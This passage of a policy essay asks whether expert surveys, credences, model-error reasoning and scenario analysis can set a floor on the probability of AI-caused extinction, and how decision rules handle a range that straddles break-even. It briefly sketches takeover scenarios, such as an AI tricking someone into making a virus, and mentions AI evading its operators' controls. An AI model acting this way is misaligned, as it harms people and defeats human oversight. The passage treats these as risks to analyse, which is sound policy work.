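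The median's doubling from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and only 51% gave 10% or more. If two respondents in a hundred had been slightly less worried, the median would have fallen below 10%, quite possibly back to 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, who debated for months and earned rewards for persuading each other. About half were experts on particular risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting shorter-term events. The institute asked separately about extinction by 2100 and about a catastrophe by then that kills at least 10% of humanity.

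| Survey or tournament | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (three versions pooled) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None in the general version | 10% | Mean 18.2%, lower quartile 1% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | |
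| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | |
| Tournament, AI experts | At least 10% of people die | 2100 | 12% | |
| Tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% of people die | 2100 | 2.1% | |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates barely converged in the tournament. Across both groups, one in twenty people put the risk of extinction at about one in a million or lower, and one in twenty put it at 37% or higher. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero.

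It isn't obvious which group to trust more. The AI experts know more about the technology and the superforecasters know more about forecasting, but neither group has a record of predicting extinctions. The choice matters because a floor of 3% would comfortably support the programme above, while a floor of 0.38% would not.

### Who answers

A floor that every respondent accepts would have to be zero. The lower quartile, 1%, is more useful and happens to match Jones's benchmark, but it shows only that about three-quarters of respondents think the risk is at least that high.

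The people who answered may also be unusually worried. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objects that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the survey in the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates that year, but this doesn't show how worried the non-respondents were.

In the worst case for non-response, everyone AI Impacts invited in 2024 who didn't answer the extinction question would have said zero. The 1,489 people who did answer were 7.5% of those invited and gave a mean of 18.2%, so the mean across all the invited researchers would still be about 1.4%, though the median would be zero. This sets a floor on the researchers' average opinion, but that floor supports a lower bound on the risk only if their average opinion is evidence about the risk.

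Smaller and less careful samples can be far off. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the question. The paper attributes much of the difference to self-selection.

The same caution applies to statements from people at AI companies, which have had heavy press coverage since September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. His estimate comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that its sample isn't representative, as the Czech site SMARTmania notes in *Šance na vyhynutí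 lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree. Nobody should ignore such people, who have seen the systems up close. But one can't tell from a dozen interviews how many of their colleagues would have said 0.1%. (The AI Impacts survey doesn't settle this, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less at the venues it draws on, so it probably has too few of them.)

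Agreement between sources can also be misleading when one draws on the other. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the latest median for human researchers, but Kauk warns that the models' answers probably echo published polls in their training data. Citing the models as further evidence for 10% would then probably count the same researchers twice.

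### Giving some weight to the pessimists

An official doesn't have to agree with the pessimists to get a floor from them. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the true risk is 5% or more, and has no firm view otherwise. Her average estimate must be at least 1%. The lowest it could be is if the risk is exactly 5% in the pessimistic cases and zero in all the others, and 20% of 5% is 1%. In general, for any risk level *x*,

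average *p* ≥ *x* × (her credence that *p* is at least *x*)

where her credence is how likely she thinks it is. Mathematicians know this as Markov's inequality.

She can raise the floor by being more specific. If she assigns a quarter of that 20% credence to a risk of 30% or more, the floor becomes 15% × 5% + 5% × 30% = 2.25%.

This is a floor on the official's average, and it can be much higher than the lowest estimate she finds credible. The engineer who looked at older roads was confident that her own road had at least a 10% chance of a crash. The official, by contrast, may think it more likely than not that extinction from AI is practically impossible, and her average is still at least 1%. If she approves the programme, she should think the money will probably turn out to have been wasted, if anyone ever finds out, just as most people who buy fire insurance never have a fire.

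A decision based on expected value should use the average, provided that the programme would remove at least about 0.3% of the risk if the pessimists are right. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. An official who uses a high probability from someone like him should also ask what he thinks a research grant would achieve.

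Her credence of 20% is a judgement, and a colleague who says 2% gets a floor of only 0.1%. So they still disagree, but now about the credence. I think that is progress, because credences are easier to challenge. About a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 25% or more. The colleague has to believe there is at most a 2% chance that the risk is even a fifth as high as they say. He may have good reasons, but he should be able to state them.

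The method gets worse as the credences get smaller. Someone could assign a 0.1% credence to a prophet who is certain that the world will end, and derive a floor of 0.1%. Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger extracts money by threatening a harm so large that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". That seems right for a credence of 20% spread over a large part of a scientific field, but it doesn't justify a floor that rests on one person's word.

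### Why a tiny estimate is hard to defend

Some people have an argument that the risk is negligible. Perhaps they think that no computer program could gain control of enough physical equipment to kill everyone, and they put the chance at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the probability that matters is

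P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

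A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and most flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric, a mistake much like the mismatch of units in Jones's model.

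Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately. A sceptic about AI might be 95% sure of her general theory that intelligence alone confers little power, 90% sure that she has applied it correctly to future systems, and 99% sure of her arithmetic. Multiplying these gives about an 85% chance that her argument is sound. If she would put the risk at 4% if the argument were unsound, the remaining 15% chance commits her to an overall risk of at least 0.6%, however small her original estimate was.

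Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion can noticeably change the estimate only by raising it, because it is already close to zero. For the same reason, doubt can noticeably change a 99.9% estimate of extinction only by lowering it. When an estimate is moderate, the true risk might just as easily be lower as higher. Ord and colleagues expect the correction to an estimate of 10% to be trivial, so model error doesn't justify raising an estimate from 1% to 5%.

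A very low risk estimate is more credible when two independent arguments support it, because they are much less likely to both be wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. But physicists also had separate evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. Advanced AI has no comparable natural experiment to support a very low estimate of its risk.

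The floor this method gives depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails, and *Probing the Improbable* can't supply that number for AI. A sceptic who is 85% sure of her argument, and who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 if it fails, has a floor of about 1 in 70,000. So model error is a good reply to someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, but it won't produce a floor of 0.6% unless the sceptic already grants a risk of a few per cent if her argument fails.

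### A low estimate and what it measures

The lowest published figure that looks like an estimate of AI risk is 0.002% to 0.006% over a century, from Herzog's *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (2024). If the chance of extinction were 0.002%, the $100 billion programme would not be worth its cost, because removing the risk completely would be worth $68 billion on the assumptions used earlier. At 0.006%, the programme would have to remove about half of the risk to break even.

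But Herzog's range covers what he calls "normal" risks from AI. He says the level for human extinction is "significantly higher" but gives no number. He also recommends prohibiting applications that pose an existential risk, which would be odd if he thought the chance was 1 in 50,000.

His method cannot estimate the probability of extinction, because nothing like an AI catastrophe appears in its data. He fits a curve to US productivity growth from 1950 to 2034 (the last years are projections), derives low, middle and high growth paths, and converts them into probabilities with a model linking AI use to economic stability. Yet he multiplies those probabilities by the value of all 8 billion lives, as if the "normal" event would kill everyone, to get his range of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion in expected costs.

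Anyone who still wanted to read the range as a risk of extinction would have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in the model and thinks the risk is 1% if it is wrong. The reader's estimate is then about 0.1%, some 25 times Herzog's middle figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the model is wrong.

### Adding up scenarios

The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta. It specifies the time, amount of explosive and wind direction. No such attack has happened, but the insurers have to give a figure. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI. One team would write detailed stories about catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would estimate each one's probability and damage. Officials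 would combine the results, and everyone would repeat the process as they thought of new scenarios.

In this model, catastrophes fall into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group, so she estimates the probability of extinction as zero. Each round of writing stories about possible catastrophes moves some events from the third group to the second, where someone can estimate their expected cost.

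One way to build a floor is to add the probabilities of separate scenarios. If the scenarios can't happen together, the total probability of catastrophe is at least their sum, because anything nobody has thought of can only add to it. Floors of 0.3% for a catastrophe with an engineered disease, 0.2% for a gradual loss of control and 0.1% for an attack through weapons systems would give a combined floor of 0.6%. If the scenarios overlap, one has to subtract the overlap. Unlike a survey median, this figure would come with reasons that a critic could examine one by one.

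The probability of each scenario is hard to estimate. Suppose that an AI system can kill everyone with a virus only if it wants to, designs one that would work, gets someone to make it, avoids detection and spreads it to every inhabited place. If each step has a 40% chance given the ones before it, the scenario has a probability of about 1%. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is 0.001%. Reasonable people could defend either set of estimates, and the results differ by a factor of about a thousand.

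The experts in the Scripps News article disagree in this way. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into making a virus and releasing it. Soares suggests that it might use an automated laboratory and need no human help. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Anyone defending a floor for this scenario needs to answer Xing's objection, although it applies to only one step, and a system that failed once might try again or try something else.

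People also tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, although every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues would keep the writers separate from the underwriters, which should help counter this bias. They hope the process will temper both overreaction and complacency, so it could well produce a lower floor than advocates want.

Underwriters are good at pricing hurricane risk partly because they lose money when they get the price wrong. Nobody will collect on an extinction policy, so underwriters would have less financial pressure to estimate that risk accurately than they would for a large cyberattack. *Dark Speculation* so far offers a procedure but no probability of extinction.

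### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject any estimate of the probability of extinction by AI as a basis for policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of craters. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events or accepted theory to use, so they must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to treat the resulting numbers as more than feelings.

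They also doubt that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events, and arithmetic supports them. A forecaster might say 1% for events whose true chance is 0.01%, a hundredfold error, which is enough to turn a good programme into a bad one. After a hundred such questions, none of the events will normally have happened. But if 1% had been right, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none, so her record would look fine. Exposing the error with reasonable confidence would take about 300 questions, all about events similar enough to extinction to be relevant.

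The most serious objection to taking a floor from a survey is that forecasters may be unable to tell 1% from 0.01%. If so, neither the lower quartile nor the superforecasters' median is good evidence for a floor, and averaging a thousand answers won't remove a bias the respondents share.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities. Doing nothing is also a choice, so an official has to decide using whatever evidence there is. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had no large trials either. But they had seals from earlier flights that hot gas had visibly damaged, and that was better evidence about the next launch than anyone has about extinction.

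The reply shows that an official who refuses to estimate the probability but rejects the programme on cost-benefit grounds is acting as though the probability were below the break-even point. It doesn't show that the probability is above that point. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they don't claim that the risk is zero. They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Protecting AI companies from hackers might qualify, since its other benefits could justify its cost without any floor on the probability. A programme whose only benefit is a lower chance of extinction can't pass that test, so on this view a government should never fund one, however small its cost. That seems too strict to me, since governments pay to track asteroids.

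Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News article that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. No observation before the event could refute a claim that the chance of extinction is 10%. The objection applies equally to a claim that the chance is below 0.01%, so it isn't a reason for or against spending. It does support preferring claims that lead to predictions people can check sooner, such as whether a system will evade its operators' controls in a test.

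A related objection is that every floor above zero rests on an assumption, and I think this is true. A floor based on a survey assumes that researchers' opinions track the risk. The inequality requires a credence that the pessimists are right, the formula for model error requires a risk for the case where the argument fails, and an underwriter needs a probability for each step. None of these methods can derive a figure like 0.6% from complete ignorance, but they can show people what else they would have to believe to reject a floor. For example, someone who puts the risk below 0.01% must have less than a 1% credence that it is 1% or more. Many people would hesitate to be that confident, though being so confident is not a logical error.

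### Errors that break a floor

The most common mistake in using these numbers is to confuse the events they describe. Gizmodo reported the 2023 survey as a 5% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity", although the question also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive. The probability of the wider event can't be lower than that of extinction alone, so it gives an upper bound for extinction but no lower bound. The gap may be large. In the tournament, both groups thought a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was at least four times as likely as extinction. The institute asked about a disaster on that scale again in spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carries in Greek, and advocates should not present the answers as probabilities of extinction.

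Some definitions are even broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. A case for spending could use that probability, but it would have to lower the value of the loss from $3.4 quadrillion to something closer to $100 billion.

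Time horizons cause a similar problem. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI as reportedly saying 70% within three years, which is about 33% a year. The sevenfold gap between the stated figures is therefore a gap of more than thirtyfold in annual risk. The same source quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no horizon, so his figure can't be converted to an annual risk. The general AI Impacts question also gives no horizon. If a respondent is thinking of the next five centuries, most of the deaths she is considering are of people not yet born, and the $10 million that present Americans would pay to save themselves doesn't apply to those deaths.

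Forecasters also differ in what they expect governments to do. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it is too high for the basic test, which allows for safety work that would happen anyway. Most surveys don't specify what governments will do, so a respondent may say 2% because she expects a large government programme to halve the risk from 4%. As long as the programme would help, her 2% is a safe floor for the risk without it, but not a safe ceiling. As a commenter on Hanania's article points out, forecasters may be calm because they expect regulation, in which case their calm is no argument against regulating.

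Finally, the method of combining the answers can matter more than the answers. IFLScience reported the 2023 survey's 5% as the mean, but the mean was three times as high. Consider four experts who say 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 25%. Their mean is 9% and their median is 5.5%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds, another common method, gives 2.4%. If the first expert changes her answer to one in a billion, the mean and the median barely move, but the geometric figure falls below 0.1%.

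The mean is the right choice if one treats the experts as rival theories, one of which is correct, as the inequality about credences assumes. If their answers are noisy readings of the same evidence, the median or the geometric average is often more accurate, because a few extreme answers can't raise it much. Both descriptions probably apply in part to the AI Impacts respondents, so an advocate should say which method she used and check whether her case still holds with another.

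Suppose an official tries to derive a floor on the probability of extinction from the latest survey. She guesses that extinction makes up a third of the risk respondents had in mind, and that half of that extinction risk falls within the next twenty years. If she starts from the lower quartile of 1%, she gets about 0.17%, and the $100 billion programme has to remove about 1.8% of the risk to break even. If she starts from the mean of 18.2%, she gets about 3%, and the programme has to remove only 0.1% of the risk.

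## Deciding when the probability range straddles break-even

Surveys and scenarios usually give an official a range of probabilities but no reliable way to tell which value is right. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this bounded uncertainty. The official's decision should depend on where the break-even probability falls relative to the range.

Suppose the $100 billion programme removes 5% of the risk, however high the risk is. Its break-even probability is 0.06%. If the official can defend a range of 0.1% to 10%, she should approve the programme, because it is worth $170 billion even at the floor. If her range is 0.001% to 0.05%, she should reject it, because it is worth at most $85 billion. Her attitude to uncertainty makes no difference in either case, since one choice is better at every probability in her range.

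### A range from 0.01% to 10%

If the official can defend only 0.01% as a floor and 10% as a ceiling, the break-even probability lies inside her range. At $10 million per life, the expected losses are:

| | Probability is 0.01% | Probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the programme | $340 billion | $340 trillion |
| Expected loss with the programme, plus its cost | $423 billion | $323.1 trillion |
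| Net benefit of the programme | −$83 billion | $16.9 trillion |

Funding the programme is a mistake at the floor. Refusing to fund it is a mistake at the ceiling, and that mistake costs about 200 times as much. (The benefit at the ceiling comes to $50,000 per American, which is more than many people could pay. Cutting it by nine tenths would not change any of the verdicts on this programme below.)

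### Averaging over the range

Under expected utility, the standard theory, the official weights every probability in the range and picks the action with the best average result. The programme costs each American only $294, so she can calculate that average in dollars. Her decision then depends only on the mean of her distribution, as Jones's total budget does, and that mean is a point probability.

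If she spreads her weight evenly between 0.01% and 10%, the mean is 5% and the programme is worth $8.5 trillion. If she instead gives equal weight to each tenfold step (0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and 1% to 10%), the mean is about 1.4% and the programme is worth $2.5 trillion. Some theorists advise treating unknown probabilities as equally likely, advice that Sunstein calls "essentially arbitrary". The two means support his view, because both come from spreading the weight evenly and one is more than three times the other.

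The choice doesn't affect the decision here. If the decision-maker puts all her weight on the two ends of the range, she would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the true probability is at the floor before the programme failed to break even.

Some people think the decision-maker should not supply weights at all. Phillips-Robins (2022) replies in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that she can't avoid it. He draws on Milton Friedman's argument that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. A commuter may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but by taking the train she acts as if it is low enough to accept.

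Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes the probabilities worth acting on. His two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers from which an observer could infer probabilities. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on it. It seems right both that a decision implies a probability and that the official may have no good reason to pick any particular one. She might therefore prefer a rule that uses only the ends of the range, which are easier to defend. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), the econometrician Charles Manski gives a general principle for such cases: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

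### Requiring every probability to agree

Under the economist Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, as stated in *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), a person clearly prefers one policy to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability she considers plausible. The programme loses money at 0.01% but is better than doing nothing at 10%, so the rule doesn't rank the two. Bewley suggested that people in this position stay with the status quo.

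This is the only rule considered here for which a floor above break-even is necessary as well as sufficient. It suits someone who thinks a government should not take people's money until the case is convincing on any reasonable view. But the result depends on what the government is already doing. If Congress had funded the programme last year, an official following the same rule would keep it going until somebody could defend a ceiling below 0.06%. The rule also gives a veto to whoever has the lowest credible estimate. One forecaster who says 0.01% would block the money even if everyone else on the panel said 5%.

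### Judging by the worst case

Lashkari suggests that a government might plan for the worst probability in its range. This corresponds to maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Under this rule, the government picks the action whose worst expected result is least bad.

Here the worst case is the ceiling, a 10% chance of extinction, whether or not she funds the programme. The expected loss there is $340 trillion without the programme and $323.1 trillion with it, so she funds it. To get the opposite answer, she would have to apply the rule to the bottom row of the table, where doing nothing always scores zero and the programme's worst result is −$83 billion, at the floor. That would guard against wasting money, but it would treat doing nothing as safe when its expected loss at the ceiling is $340 trillion.

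Using the ceiling doesn't always favour spending. In an earlier example, $100 billion bought $340 billion of safety if the problem of controlling AI was manageable, but only $68 billion if it was very hard and the risk was 20%. The very hard scenario is the worst case with or without the programme, and in it the programme costs more than it achieves, so an official who uses maxmin would turn it down, even though it is worth $204 billion on average if the scenarios are equally likely. She would also turn it down if its relative risk reduction might be zero, because the worst case would then be a high risk and a useless programme.

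In a milder version, the official gives a weight, called alpha, to the worst case and the rest to the best. As *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out, this *α-maxmin* model works directly from the range, without a probability distribution over it. She still has to choose alpha. She would fund the programme that always removes 5% of the risk at any alpha above 0.5%, for the same reason that she would have to be 99.5% sure of the floor to reject it.

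### Comparing the two mistakes

Manski prefers a rule called *minimax regret*. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the official could have achieved had she known the truth. She picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Her largest possible regret is $83 billion if she funds the programme and $16.9 trillion if she doesn't, so she funds it.

When benefits are proportional to the probability, the rule reduces to checking whether the midpoint of the range is above break-even. With a floor of 0.01%, any ceiling above about 0.11% is enough, whether it is 1% or 50%. The decision-maker only has to show that she can't rule out probabilities a little above 0.11%, which is much easier than establishing a floor at that level.

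Manski has mostly applied the rule to medical treatment, where a health agency can give one drug to some patients and a different drug to others. He shows that splitting patients in this way reduces the largest possible regret. If *M*(*B*) is the most that treatment *B* could gain over *A*, and *M*(*A*) the most that *A* could gain over *B*, the share who should get *B* is

*M*(*B*) / [*M*(*A*) + *M*(*B*)]

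If the safety programme could be scaled down with no loss of efficiency, the same formula would apply to its budget. The share to fund would be $16.9 trillion divided by the sum of $16.9 trillion and $83 billion, or 99.5%.

The rules disagree more when the programme does less. The next table adds a version that removes only 0.2% of the risk, roughly what Jones's risk function implies, which has a break-even probability of about 1.5%:

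| Rule | Programme removes 5% of the risk | Programme removes 0.2% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, weight spread evenly | Fund (worth $8.5 trillion) | Fund (worth $340 billion) |
| Expected value, equal weight on each tenfold step | Fund (worth $2.5 trillion) | Reject (worth $98 billion) |
| Unanimity | Keep the status quo | Keep the status quo |
| Maxmin | Fund | Fund |
| Minimax regret | Fund all or 99.5% | Fund all or 85% |

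For the weaker programme, the decision can depend on the shape of the distribution or on the ceiling. If the official lowers the ceiling from 10% to 2%, she still funds the programme under maxmin but not under minimax regret, which now requires a ceiling of at least 2.9%.

### Waiting, and choosing whose range to use

She could also wait for better information. Sunstein notes that Circular A-4 suggested deferring a decision when data are lacking, but warned that delay has costs. Suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the probability is 0.01% or 10%, and that the programme's benefits come evenly over a decade. Waiting would save $83 billion if the probability is 0.01%, but would lose a tenth of the benefit, or $1.7 trillion, if it is 10%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of the higher figure is below about 5%. Real research would also be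 much less conclusive than this example assumes.

Manski suggests dividing the population between treatments, observing the results and adjusting the shares each period. An official funding AI safety can't observe whether the first instalment prevented extinction, but she can find out whether it produced working tests or security measures that keep intruders out. That would help narrow the range for the relative risk reduction.

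The range may come from experts who disagree, and Mudekereza opens his paper with conflicting expert views on AI, from medical advances to human extinction. He considers a planner who wants to combine people's beliefs and tastes but worries that everyone's model of the world is wrong. Under his conditions, she always adopts one person's belief and disregards the others, rather than averaging them. This is partly because she sees an average of two models as a statistical artefact with less support than either model. If one expert thinks AI systems will be easy to control and another thinks they won't, there may be no theory that supports the figure halfway between their estimates.

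The result is a reason for caution about using a survey mean, but it doesn't show which expert to believe, and AI is only the opening example. The February 2026 revision, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, applies the result to medical treatment and macroeconomics. Averaging becomes possible again if people have different tastes and share some beliefs. A rough analogy for AI is two experts with ranges of 0.01% to 1% and 0.5% to 10%. Their ranges overlap between 0.5% and 1%, and the programme that removes 5% of the risk passes at every probability in the overlap. This approach doesn't work if the experts' ranges don't overlap.

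Every rule that uses a ceiling has the further weakness that the ceiling may be too low. As Carpenter and colleagues argue, nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so a ceiling built from known scenarios may leave some out. A floor built from known scenarios still holds even if others are missing.

### Does uncertainty make safety more valuable?

The official may dislike not knowing the odds. Peter Klibanoff and colleagues published a model of this in 2005, called *smooth ambiguity aversion*. In it, she gives a weight to each probability in her range and calculates expected well-being at each. Before averaging, she applies a curve that makes bad results count for more, so she acts as if the high probabilities were more likely than she thinks. If she gives even odds to 0.01% and 10%, she might act as if the 10% had a 70% chance, which raises the probability she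 uses from about 5% to 7%. Unlike maxmin, this model needs a full set of weights.

Ambiguity aversion can also affect the break-even probability by raising the value of a statistical life (VSL). *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) finds that this happens if extra wealth matters more to people when they are alive than when they are dead. Ambiguity aversion then works like an increase in the risk that people think they face, so this is a form of the "dead anyway" effect described earlier. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, raising the perceived risk from 5% to 10% increases the VSL by only about 6%, which would barely change the break-even probability. Treich concludes that the effect can't justify the large premium for ambiguity that environmental policy seems to contain. Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe therefore doesn't justify doubling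 the $10 million VSL.

Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't guarantee that more ambiguity raises the VSL, as Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey show in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*. In *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), an earlier version of his paper, Treich says that the aversion makes self-protection feel cheaper but may also reduce its benefit. The two scenarios with a manageable and a very hard problem show how the benefit could fall in the case of AI. An official who gives them even odds, but acts as if the very hard one had a 90% chance, values the programme at $95 billion instead of $204 billion. Her worry about the scenario in which the programme does little leads her to reject it.

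### When the tail matters more than the middle

The economist Martin Weitzman used climate change to argue that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins illustrates the argument with an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide has a 90% chance of warming the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, warming above about six degrees is very unlikely. If they follow a distribution with a *fat tail*, in which extreme outcomes are much more common, the chance of warming above ten degrees could be greater than 1%. Scientists don't know which distribution is right, because they have never seen the extremes.

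Weitzman's *dismal theorem* is that the expected loss is infinite under certain assumptions. In a simplified version with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the harm from losing consumption roughly doubles each time consumption halves. If each further halving is 40% as likely as the one before, each step adds 0.8 times as much expected harm as the last, and the total is finite. If it is 60% as likely, each step adds 1.2 times as much, and the total grows without limit. Society should then give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk, however mild the most likely outcome.

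In his reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the climate economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude many uncertain situations. In a later paper, he attributes the infinite expected loss to the combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure.

The loss from extinction is limited. People can't lose more than their lives, and they accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards, so they don't treat death as infinitely bad. In the running example, the loss is at most $3.4 quadrillion. A limit avoids an infinite total, but Phillips-Robins warns that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. In the simplified version with 60%, stopping after 40 halvings gives a total about 40 times as large as stopping after 20. For AI, the equivalent choice is whether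 to count future generations, which multiplied the loss by about 44,000 in Walsh's calculation.

Weitzman's broader point still holds despite the reply. When extreme outcomes account for most of the expected loss, the central estimate of the damage is not much use. An economist's forecast that AI will most likely speed up growth somewhat, even if correct, is little help in deciding whether to fund a programme to prevent extinction. The same applies to a range of probabilities. If the official gives equal weight to each tenfold step between 0.01% and 10%, her median is 0.3%. But about 90% of the programme's expected benefit comes from probabilities above 1%, which have a third of her weight. She would learn more by checking whether she can rule out those probabilities than by refining the median.

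### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Critics object that this way of thinking can justify anything, as in Pascal's mugging. Phillips-Robins points out that if extinction is bad enough, a tiny chance of preventing it will outweigh a programme that is almost certain to save thousands of people from air pollution. Philosophers call willingness to follow such calculations *fanaticism*.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject in principle. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is better than saving one person for certain. Lowering that chance very slightly seems worthwhile if the number of people saved rises enormously. Repeating this step enough times makes the chance arbitrarily small. Anyone who wants to stop has to name a step at which a tiny fall in the odds is not worth a vast increase in lives saved.

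A government could ignore all risks below some threshold, and the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. But the decision then depends on how the agency divides up the risk. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, an agency would ignore an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 but act on the same risk measured over a decade, when it is about 1 in 2,000.

A better response is to be more suspicious of enormous claims. Most policies have modest effects, so a claim that one policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain an error than a claim that it will save ten. Phillips-Robins notes that, on some plausible models, the expected value of a policy falls as the claimed benefit rises. He proposes that agencies give a convincing argument in words whenever their numbers rest on a very low probability of a very large effect.

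This objection mostly doesn't apply to the $100 billion programme when the analysis counts only Americans alive today. The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 1 in 34,000, and people routinely pay to avoid risks that small. The floor it needs, 0.06%, is small but not absurdly so.

The objection becomes serious when the reduction is well below 1 in a million, where there is little evidence about what people would pay and none about whether the programme works. A reduction of 1 in a million would justify spending at most $3.4 billion and, if the programme removes 5% of the risk, corresponds to a floor of 0.002%. So the objection applies mainly to cheap proposals, such as single research grants, and to cases that count distant generations. With Walsh's figures for future people, the $100 billion programme would break even at a probability of 1 in 75 million, which nobody can distinguish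 from zero.

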